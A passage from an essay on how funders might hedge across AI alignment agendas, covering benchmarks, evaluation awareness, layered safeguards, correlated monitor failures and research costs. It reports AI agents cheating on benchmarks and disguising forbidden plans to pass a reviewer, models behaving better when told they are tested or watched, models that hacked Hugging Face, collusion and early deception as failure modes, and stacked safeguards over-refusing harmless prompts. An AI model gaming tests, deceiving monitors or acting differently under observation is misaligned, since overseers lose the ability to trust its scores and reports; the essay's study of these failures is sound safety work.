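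The contest also narrowed the range of methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' proposals used one published technique, in which the model trains on its own honest answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. If the sycophancy technique had a hidden weakness, nearly all the proposals for sycophancy would fail together. That should concern a funder who wants a hedge, though not one who only wants the best score.

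When Chen and colleagues made the agents propose more original methods for these two failures, the new methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the old ones. On Petri, the new method for power seeking did much better than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy did worse. Two reasonable tests of the same failure thus ranked the methods differently, and nobody knows which test better predicts behavior in real use.

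Some important failures have no benchmark. They may be too rare to show up in a test, or may appear only in more capable models or in work that lasts for days. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive further extensive training on other tasks, which is how companies make their models more capable. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", which describes the evidence better.

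Success is even harder to judge for a method meant for systems that people can't supervise, because people would have to assess results they don't fully understand. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, considers a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to align the next. The plan might find no solution, and the researchers would know they had failed. Or the research might look convincing but contain a serious error that neither people nor AI systems noticed, and the researchers would wrongly believe they had succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues think this second failure is a real danger even if none of the AI systems is trying to cause harm. It corresponds to the failing deployments in the calculation, when nobody knows that the test is unreliable.

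Researchers, human or automated, may also try to raise the score instead of pursuing the goal. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to resemble the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because cheating still tends to show in the model's written reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

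### Models that recognize tests

A model may also detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. The wartime managers, by contrast, could assume that a uranium sample behaved the same way in a laboratory as in a bomb.

Models are fairly good at spotting tests when asked to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 records of tests mixed with 333 records of real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models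 went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, but a model that can may not think about it otherwise. Reading what models write isn't enough to tell whether they do. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal activity that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations in all six open models they examined. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise finds that models very rarely mention being in a test, and cautions that they may sometimes notice without revealing it.

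It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. In some, strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change depended on the model. In another, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had little or no effect on its answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that recognizing a test, acting on it and controlling that reaction are separate abilities.

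Some models respond to what they are told about oversight. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models were given a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told they might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

The error can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models often guessed that they were in a test but misjudged its purpose. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed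 that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The match between test and real cases was only approximate, and six models are a small sample.

The evidence suggests that the error in models' scores varies from model to model, so a funder who used the scores to rank agendas could get the order wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes tests that tempt a model to cheat on its task. In one of them, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 per cent. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

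Across all the tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and its nearest rival, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30 per cent. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, Fable exploited the flaw, and peralice had the impression that it lied and took advantage of weak scoring about as much as Opus did. The finding came from a few days' work, and the post calls it very tentative. If it holds up, the benchmark measured how well the two models detected a trap at least as much as how honest they were.

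Heidari and colleagues note that an outside group tested an Anthropic model but declined to assess its alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test. That was probably the right decision, since a pass would have meant little. But a model that recognized the tests and didn't mention it might well have received a favourable report.

Researchers can partly address this. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and rejected any method that made the model better at recognizing tests. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and AI auditors that search for misbehaviour. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports the company's view that the three together give stronger evidence than any one alone. The earlier calculation with two tests supports that view if the methods make different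 mistakes. Monitoring real use helps most here because the model has no artificial setting to notice, but it can only find a problem after people start using the system.

Today's scores can still help developers choose between two ways of reducing sycophancy. The objection matters more for agendas aimed at very capable systems, because a system that is good enough at recognizing tests could pass whether or not its alignment had worked. The test in the calculation would then pass 90 per cent of failing agendas as well as 90 per cent of working ones. With three agendas, developers would deploy a working one 40 per cent of the time, the same as picking at random, and a failing one 60 per cent of the time.

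## Agendas as layers used together, and whether they fail together

Developers who can't tell which of several agendas works can use them all if the methods can run together in one system. Harm then occurs only if every method fails. In the earlier example of three independent agendas, this gives the full 78 per cent chance of safety. Engineers call this approach defence in depth. Nuclear power stations depend on it. Operators expect the plant to run reliably, but they also monitor it and prepare for emergencies in case it doesn't.

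### Stacking protections

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles. OpenAI thinks it likely that no single method will make AI safe. It trains models to keep to core values, handle conflicting instructions and withstand malicious inputs, among other things, and then adds monitoring and information security around the finished model. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model designed to work for long periods because of incidents with it. It then rebuilt the safeguards around defence in depth, with monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions.

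*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's two planned lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to try to train an aligned model, partly by using AI to help people supervise it. The second assumes that this training may have failed, so it treats the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what the model can access and monitoring what it does. Interpretability is supposed to strengthen both.

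Dung and Mai report that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on that plan, argued in 2025 that his field is best thought of as one layer in a larger defence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he called for a portfolio of different methods that each add some confidence. He has become enthusiastic about probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity.

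Dung and Mai contrast this approach with the search for a single, extremely reliable technique. A catastrophe would be so harmful that its probability has to be tiny, and they doubt any one technique could make it small enough, because people make mistakes writing safety code and hardware breaks.

An extra layer resembles a hedge because it helps only when all the others fail. Managers can drop a hedge and stop paying for it, as the Manhattan Project did with the centrifuge in 1942, but developers who rely on a layer have to keep paying for it as long as the system runs.

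False alarms also add up, because a layer that can stop a dangerous action on its own can also stop a harmless one. If ten layers each wrongly and independently block 5 per cent of harmless requests, together they block 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this with seven safeguards around an open model. They estimated from the safeguards' separate error rates that the stack would refuse 60 per cent of harmless prompts, but it refused 83 per cent. One possible reason is that a safeguard can change the text that the next one receives. The rate in ordinary use would probably be lower, because tests for needless refusals use prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

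### Ten layers or one

Dung and Mai use a short calculation to show how much the benefit of combining safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. They compare a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 0.1, which is worse than using the single technique.

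Real techniques will fall somewhere between, but even a small chance of a shared failure removes most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a condition that defeats all ten techniques, which otherwise fail independently. The chance of a safety failure is then at least 0.01, a hundred million times higher than with full independence. Three layers would be enough to reduce it to about 0.011, so the other seven add almost no protection.

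Shared failures therefore matter more here than in the earlier hedging calculations, where a shared assumption reduced the chance of success with eight approaches from 0.98 to 0.70. Some overlap is acceptable when the goal is a good chance of at least one success, but not when the chance of failure must be one in a million.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some affect only one technique. If falsehoods turn out to be as easy to argue for as truths, debate is in trouble, but representation engineering is not. Dung and Mai concentrate on seven conditions that could defeat several techniques at once:

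- **High safety tax.** Making a system safe may cost money or performance, and developers may refuse to pay. A rule that everyone must build only AI as weak as that of 2010 would be safe, but nobody would follow it.
- **Extreme or sudden capability gains.** A technique may work up to some level of capability and fail beyond it, or fail when one generation of models is far ahead of the last.
- **Early deception.** A model may start pretending to be aligned early in its training, before the technique can correct it.
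- **Collusion.** AI systems that are supposed to check one another may cooperate against the people relying on them.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas.
- **Judging no easier than doing.** Feedback is unreliable if it is about as hard to assess an answer as to produce one.
- **Dangerous generalization.** A model may behave well in situations like those it was trained on and badly in new ones.

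The table gives Dung and Mai's verdicts. "Yes" means that the condition is a failure mode for the technique.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging no easier | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
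| Weak-to-strong generalization | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have almost identical rows because they train models in similar ways. A model first learns most of its abilities from a huge body of text. A person or another model then judges its answers, and training pushes it towards the better ones. This works only if the judge can recognize a good answer and the model applies what it learned to situations the judge never saw. A model that is already deceptive before the judging begins can give answers the judge will rate highly. The three techniques differ mainly in who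 does the judging. Human feedback avoids the problem of collusion between models because its judges are people.

A company that uses all three therefore has much less than three layers of protection. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which researchers planted a flaw in a model and could not remove it by combining human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training on difficult cases.

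Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. Deception could defeat representation engineering, but if debate works, one AI system can expose another's deception. Representation engineering doesn't need anybody to judge answers or a second AI system that might collude, and it could probably detect the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment. Dung and Mai count only one condition, dangerous generalization, clearly against both, although they overlook it for representation engineering in one passage.

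In the other columns, one technique's strength can make up for another's weakness, but a low safety tax on one technique doesn't reduce the tax on another. If developers decide that debate's tax is too high, they are left with representation engineering and no protection against early deception. The same is true if debate doesn't work, and Dung and Mai say it is an open question whether it works in practice.

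The table's entries are Dung and Mai's judgements, and they call their analysis highly exploratory and uncertain. The table also doesn't always match their explanations. It lists neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but they write that AI systems working on different parts of a task might deceive and collude. It marks capability gains as unclear for Scientist AI, but the text treats these gains as a failure mode, because a very capable system that only answers questions could still manipulate people. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two and is no longer among the techniques with the fewest. Dung and Mai give its small number of failure modes as one reason for calling it promising.

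Agendas with the same entry can also face different risks. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization all have a "yes" for capability gains, but human feedback fails when models become much more capable than people, even if this happens gradually. The other two are more at risk from a sudden jump, which would leave the current models too weak to judge the next ones, so they might still work after slow progress had made human feedback fail. A "yes" also means only a non-negligible chance, which could be 2 per cent or 90 per cent, so nobody can use the table to calculate how likely a whole stack is to fail.

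The table leaves out monitoring, access limits and other protections that don't try to align the model. Dung and Mai set these aside to keep the analysis manageable, but consider them promising because they are so different from alignment techniques. These protections make up most of Google DeepMind's second line of defence, so a real system could have more variety than the table suggests.

### Measuring whether protections fail together

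Several groups have measured how often protections fail on the same cases. Most of this work concerns AI systems that judge or filter other systems' behaviour. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five gates that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent can carry them out. The test used 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which a gate should have blocked. One gate was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action, and the other four were AI judges.

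The rules missed 13.4 per cent of the dangerous actions, and two of the judges missed 10.5 per cent each.

| Gates used together | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured | Equivalent number of independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |

The last column uses Yang's formula, which divides the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the gates' typical miss rate (their geometric mean). One judge misses 10.5 per cent, and two independent judges would miss 1.1 per cent. The two judges together actually missed 5.2 per cent, which is what 1.3 independent judges would miss. Across all the pairs and both ways of counting misses, two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, while the rules and a judge were worth between 1.8 and 2.1.

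A gate's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to a team. When a referral to a human counted as a miss, an extra pack of rules reduced the rule gate's misses by 20 per cent but caught nothing that a team of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 per cent of dangerous actions, yet it caught a few that such teams had missed. Adding the main rules to each of the four possible teams of three judges caught 86 missed actions in total, compared with 22 for adding the fourth judge. When a referral counted as a success, the totals were 31 and 21, and most of the 31 came from a single team.

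These results don't show how well the gates would stop a determined opponent, because nobody was adapting the actions to get past them. On examples from fields the rules hadn't been written for, the rules missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions, and the failures of the paired rules and judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards against opponents who adapted. Requests that defeated one safeguard tended to defeat the others, but as far as they could measure, the overlap was no greater than between two runs of the same test on a model with no safeguards. Some requests get through more easily than others, and allowing for this removed 71 per cent of the overlap among most of the pairs. They don't claim to know what caused the rest. Yang found that difficulty explained between 32 and 62 per cent of the overlap between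 judges, depending on how it was calculated.

It matters to a funder why two judges make the same mistakes. If they learned from similar data, adding a judge with a different background should help. If some cases are hard for every kind of judge, a new one will help only if it happens to do well on those cases.

AI judges seem to share mistakes for reasons beyond question difficulty. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors, and that harder questions increased the similarity only slightly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlapped most among accurate models and among models with the same developer or basic design. So developers who choose the most accurate judges may also be choosing those whose mistakes overlap most.

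*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the effect in ten AI judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the judges always err together. This made the ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21), gives the same result. By that formula, no number of such judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8, independent ones.

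Using a different kind of judge doesn't always prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI system, built to make decisions, and found that they mostly went wrong in the same places. AI systems that write software also share failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five of them gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

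Probes might fail on different cases from judges that read text, because they use a model's internal activations instead. The evidence is mixed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes did about as well as medium-sized language models at spotting conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, using a fraction of the compute, but left open whether they could catch anything that the text doesn't reveal. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes have matched or beaten text-based monitors at some tasks, including detecting certain lies, but access to a model's internals didn't improve an AI system that audits other models for misalignment. These results compare accuracy, and two equally accurate detectors could miss the same cases or different ones.

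None of these experiments tests Dung and Mai's table directly, because they compare detectors and finished models instead of alignment training methods. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different techniques and check whether the copies misbehave in the same situations. Researchers could do this now for well-defined faults such as sycophancy, but not for deception by systems far more capable than today's, which accounts for most of the danger.

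### When methods can be combined

Layers can back each other up only if they work in the same system. Lenfle argues that the Manhattan Project could combine its uranium processes because conditions were ideal. Each process produced enriched uranium, and nothing else passed between the plants. When approaches can't be linked so simply, managers can only choose the best one or pursue each to completion, as the project did with uranium and plutonium.

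The enrichment plants ran in series and all depended on the last one, so they did not provide defence in depth. But AI developers who want to layer alignment techniques face a similar engineering problem.

Some techniques come close to meeting Lenfle's condition. Dung and Mai think human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability methods are largely compatible, because each can adjust a model that already has its abilities, and another can then be applied to the result. But the three training methods among these have nearly the same failure modes. Debate and iterated amplification fit less easily, because they rely on a system learning its abilities and alignment together. Scientist AI needs a new design and new training, and only experiments can show whether it would fit into the current process.

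Even compatible training methods are harder to use in sequence than the enrichment plants were. Slightly enriched uranium kept its enrichment when it went into the next plant, but a model may lose what it has learned when it is trained further. Emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of later training can undo good behaviour across a wide range of situations, so developers have to test the finished model again after every change.

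Protections that stay outside the model are easier to add. A gate like Yang's needs only the text of a proposed action to give a verdict, and Scientist AI might also guard systems built by other methods. But Shah and colleagues warn against using a monitor's verdicts to train the model it watches, since the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Two separate protections, the monitor and the training, would then fail together.

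Dung and Mai would also keep some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, it would help to have a training method ready that makes resistance less likely. A reserve method doesn't have to be compatible with the ones in use, because it would replace them. This is the kind of hedge the Manhattan Project made with its parallel routes to bomb material, and it seems the better plan for agendas that can't be used in the same system.

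### Funding for difference

Dung and Mai conclude that funders should often prefer a technique that fails for different reasons, even if it is less reliable on its own. In Yang's measurements, 10.5 per cent of dangerous actions get through a single AI judge. Adding a second, equally accurate judge reduces this to 5.2 per cent. Adding the fixed rules instead reduces it to 1.3 per cent, although they are less accurate than either judge.

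The different layer could be much weaker than the second judge and still be the better choice. The second judge roughly halves the number of dangerous actions that get through. A layer whose misses were independent of the first judge's would do the same if it caught only half of the dangerous actions. But the crude list of 50 patterns, though certainly different, caught too little to help much.

A funder should therefore ask how likely a proposed technique is to fail when the existing ones have failed. Most grant applications don't answer that. Dung and Mai suggest that researchers who describe their method's limitations should also say which other methods share them, and funders could require this. Reviewers shouldn't accept a new theory or an unusual design as proof that a technique will fail in different cases, since two different kinds of AI judge still made mostly the same mistakes.

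Sometimes it makes more sense to address the shared weakness directly. In Dung and Mai's table, dangerous generalization threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore call for more research on how models generalize from alignment training. This research could make six of the seven techniques more reliable at once, though it wouldn't add a layer.

Shah and colleagues, however, think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on protections that developers can quickly add to the current way of building models. That is reasonable if time is short, but it favours the techniques that Dung and Mai found most alike. The plan also assumes that capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps, and Dung and Mai count reliance on that assumption as a weakness of four of their seven techniques. Limits on what a model can access depend less on how it was trained,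 so they could still reduce the damage if the training methods failed together.

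## What a hedge costs in money, researchers and time

Google DeepMind's planners prefer protections that developers can add quickly because they think time may be short. A funder considering a second agenda may run out of experienced researchers or computing power before it runs out of time. The second agenda does little harm to the first if it uses resources the funder has to spare, but a great deal if it takes away researchers or computing power.

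### What the wartime managers had to spare

The Manhattan Project had plenty of money. By Ord's figures, spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. In one passage he puts the peak at a two-thousandth of GDP, but his other numbers support the higher figure. The whole programme cost about 0.75 per cent of a year's GDP, as much as nine days of the country's war effort, and 1944 accounted for half of it.

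Building the plants took about two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and about two thirds of its labour. In June 1944 contractors employed a little over 125,000 people on the project, almost one in a thousand Americans. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so around 500,000 worked on it at one time or another.

Scientists were much harder to find than money. Between 6,000 and 10,000 took part in the Manhattan Project, according to an estimate that Ord obtained from the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Scientific work took only about 8 per cent of the budget, but a bigger budget could not have produced many more leading physicists before the war ended, and radar projects also needed them. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Ord thinks Germany's main handicap in the nuclear race was a lack of exceptional scientists, many of whom the Nazis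 had driven out.

Ord divides the work into "insight", the sudden progress that very talented people can make, and "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy. Uranium enrichment required an enormous amount of grind. The plants didn't always need the scientists while they slowly processed uranium, so the scientists could move to plutonium with little harm to the uranium work. The two programmes therefore competed for scientists much less than their budgets suggest. There was still some competition, because Y-12's second stage needed a new design in 1944 and researchers spent years on the barrier for K-25.

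Groves's rule that time mattered more than money was sound for building plants, but it left out scientists. If two methods had depended throughout on the same few physicists, building both plants might have delayed each of them.

### Money and people in alignment

Money for AI safety is growing fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimates for the 13 funders it covers add up to roughly $570 million given in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Those totals include some money twice and omit two funders' 2025 giving, so the growth is approximate.

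Much of this money doesn't go to alignment agendas. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 giving to technical alignment and oversight projects at only about $12 million, about 7 per cent of the broader total Coefficient Giving reports for that year. The share has probably risen since, because the $160 million for Resolution alone would be 16 per cent of $1 billion.

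Even the broad total is tiny by wartime standards, since 0.4 per cent of America's annual output of roughly $30 trillion is $120 billion. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) cites an estimate that donors could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes, and models how much could reach AI safety. He asks separately how much the field could use well.

The number of researchers is growing more slowly than funding. In September 2025 about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at 68 organizations, roughly twice as many as in 2022. That count misses many academics, several Chinese groups, and people whose employers don't describe themselves as AI safety organizations. The number has grown by about 21 per cent a year since 2010. If it grew at that rate in 2026 while funding more than tripled, funding per researcher rose about 2.7-fold.

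An extra agenda therefore disrupts existing agendas least when it attracts people they can't use. The Alignment Project's grants to economists and mathematicians do this. An economist who starts to study incentives for AI systems doesn't leave an interpretability team short of staff. The wartime programme also gained from outside recruits. British scientists joined Los Alamos in 1943, and Ord thinks the Americans would very probably not have had a bomb during the war without the British programme's help.

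Computing power and access to the most capable models are scarce in a different way. Companies can lend some computing power, as Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic did for the Alignment Project, according to Transformer. But researchers who want to change how a leading model is trained, or study its internal workings, need its developer's permission. Conceptual work needs much less computing power and model access, so it is a cheap addition to what the companies already do. OpenAI wants outsiders to do more of it, in case a fundamental breakthrough changes the alignment problem.

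The people who evaluate grants are scarce as well. The Bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving will commit about $13 million in 2026 for every full-time employee who works on AI safety, counting support staff. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million with about one full-time employee. Assessing one large proposal takes less work than assessing forty small ones, so a shortage of evaluators pushes funders towards a few big grants even when they would like more variety.

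### From a small grant to a full test

Exploring an idea can cost very little. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown. The Bulletin reports that the fund divided $132,000 among eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, an average of $16,500 each. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects within the Alignment Project that will each receive up to $165,000 a year. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, offers $300,000 to $1 million for methods of detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*.

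An organization that can carry an agenda further costs far more. FAR.AI, a research group, obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025, some of which is for building up the field (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). Resolution's grant is about 9,700 times the average grant from the Corrigibility Research Fund.

Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organizations, divides funding into three stages, each costing about ten times as much as the one before. Its organizations don't all have to work on alignment, but a funder could fund alignment agendas in the same stages. The ranges below are Tailwind's, and the other figures are illustrative.

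| Stage | Tailwind's range | Agendas funded | Cost of each | Total cost | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 30 | $1 million | $30 million | 120 (4 each) |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 5 | $10 million | $50 million | 75 (15 each) |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | 1 | $100 million | $100 million | 60 |

The whole programme costs $180 million. Funding only one agenda through all three stages would cost $111 million, so starting with 30 adds about 60 per cent. Funding five agendas through all three stages would cost $555 million.

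The first stage costs the least money but needs the most people. It takes 120 researchers, nearly a fifth of the number counted in 2025. A funder can easily afford to try 30 ideas but may not find 30 capable teams, or may find them only by hiring people away from existing agendas.

The plan also relies on early results to pick the right five agendas and then the right one, but Anthropic warned that easy methods might do best in early tests. One remedy is to keep a team of four working on each of two or three rejected ideas for a few million dollars a year, much as Los Alamos kept a small group on implosion.

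After these three stages, a developer still has to test a new alignment method by training a leading model with it. A grant alone can't secure that test, because the developer would have to risk its own computing power and perhaps its next product. The developer may also want to try only one unfamiliar method at a time, so a hedge at this stage needs at least two developers willing to try different methods.

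American spending on the bomb followed a similar pattern. The government spent about $15 million in the three years before it made a major commitment, and more than 100 times as much in the three years after. But poor management explains much of the low early spending. Small early budgets are useful only if somebody reads the results and acts on them, and Lyman Briggs, who ran the first committee, filed away the British MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

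Coefficient Giving has moved towards larger grants. Its public database lists 189 grants from its main AI fund in 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 so far in 2026, averaging $3.2 million. The true average for 2026 is higher, since the database leaves out the large grants to Resolution and Redwood Research.

### The case for fewer agendas

Some people who want much more money for alignment would spend it on a few large efforts. When the field had about 300 researchers, one of them compared its funding to giving a few laboratories small grants for basic vaccine research in the middle of a pandemic. He pointed out that all the work done on alignment until then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, so the lack of progress was weak evidence of whether the problem could be solved. On this view, a field divided among dozens of small agendas may never find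 out whether any of them works.

The earlier calculations in favour of parallel work rested on the assumption that adding an approach didn't weaken the others. That is reasonable if money is the only limit, but not if all the agendas draw on the same researchers. Suppose a funder has 40 suitable people, and the agendas succeed or fail independently. An agenda with all 40 has a 50 per cent chance of success, one with 20 has a 40 per cent chance, and one with 10 has only a 10 per cent chance because it is too small to do the important experiments.

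- One agenda with 40 people has a 0.50 chance of success.
- With two agendas of 20 people, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64.
- With four agendas of 10 people, it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34.

Funding two agendas is better than funding one, but funding four is worse than funding one. The best number depends on how large a team must be before it can do useful work. Nobody has measured this for alignment, and it surely varies between agendas. A theorist may need a few colleagues, whereas retraining a large model may take dozens of engineers.

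Many alignment teams are very small, and the 68 organizations in the 2025 count averaged nine people each. Organizations that mainly study interpretability had about 120 people in total, while those devoted to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an artificial agent should reason and decide, had about eight. If eight suitable people moved from interpretability to agent foundations, they would double the smaller field and reduce the larger one by only 7 per cent. The case for concentration is therefore stronger against starting many tiny projects than against enlarging a neglected field.

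The supply of experienced supervisors may be the tightest limit. People in the field have debated whether to give talented young researchers one to three years of funding with few conditions. That would be cheap and let each try a risky idea or two. But one participant, who chose grants for a funding platform, doubted that it would work without good mentors, useful feedback and access to leading models. Another looked through a list of professors interested in the catastrophic risks of AI. Of the dozen or so he knew something about, he guessed that only one or two would really support a student who wanted to explore. A third could recommend three or four, and thought roughly ten more might be acceptable.

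These are personal impressions about one ambitious kind of research, the search for new approaches to the core of the alignment problem. Many more people can teach students to run interpretability experiments. But a funder who wants unfamiliar agendas needs supervisors who can recognize a promising unfamiliar idea, and such supervisors seem to be especially rare.

Some critics conclude that research can't absorb billions of dollars, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. One of them would rather spend the money on political campaigns for legislation, arguing that without new laws companies can ignore whatever researchers discover. This is a fair argument about how to spend the next billion dollars, but it doesn't settle how to divide existing researchers among agendas, since campaigns mostly employ different people.

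### Whether AI can make trials cheaper

AI research agents might ease the shortage of researchers. A laboratory could try far more ideas than it has people to pursue if each attempt cost as little as the half-hour ones in Chen and colleagues' study.

Resolution is betting that agents can help with theory too. It argues that the best AI systems can now make real theoretical progress, and that theory offers more ways to check whether an answer is right than experiments aimed at raising a score do. For example, a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof. But an experienced researcher still has to judge whether the theorem describes the AI systems people care about.

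How much agents help depends on which researchers are scarce. Suppose a study takes a junior researcher 45 days and a senior researcher five more days to check. If agents do the junior researcher's part at almost no cost, the human work per study falls by 90 per cent. But if senior researchers were already fully occupied, they can check no more studies than before. They may fall behind, because cheaper research produces more studies that look finished and need checking.

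AI agents therefore help most with agendas whose results can be checked automatically, by a reliable score or a proof. A funder could give agents more of that work and move some of the researchers this frees to agendas that depend more on judgement, though not all researchers can change fields.

### Time as a choice

Groves treated time as fixed by the war, but AI developers may be able to give themselves more of it. In August 2026 an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for preparations for a possible slowdown in the development of the most capable AI. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi describes a debate about when a slowdown would be wise and whether to prepare for one. He writes that many people became more alarmed after learning that OpenAI had trained models for months with access to what amounted to a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after its models had hacked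 the AI company Hugging Face.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slowdown that would give the world an extra year or two. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic has committed to the first step, but it can't bring about the other two alone.

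More time would let the same researchers try agendas one after another. Suppose a funder has enough researchers for one agenda at a time, and developers will need a result in three years. Each attempt takes two years and has an independent 40 per cent chance of success, so the funder can complete only one. If a slowdown adds a year, the same researchers can make a second attempt if the first fails, which raises the overall chance of success to 64 per cent. Without the slowdown, the funder would need twice as many researchers to reach 64 per cent.

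The gain depends on whether the extra time allows another attempt. If each attempt took three years, two extra years would leave the second attempt unfinished.

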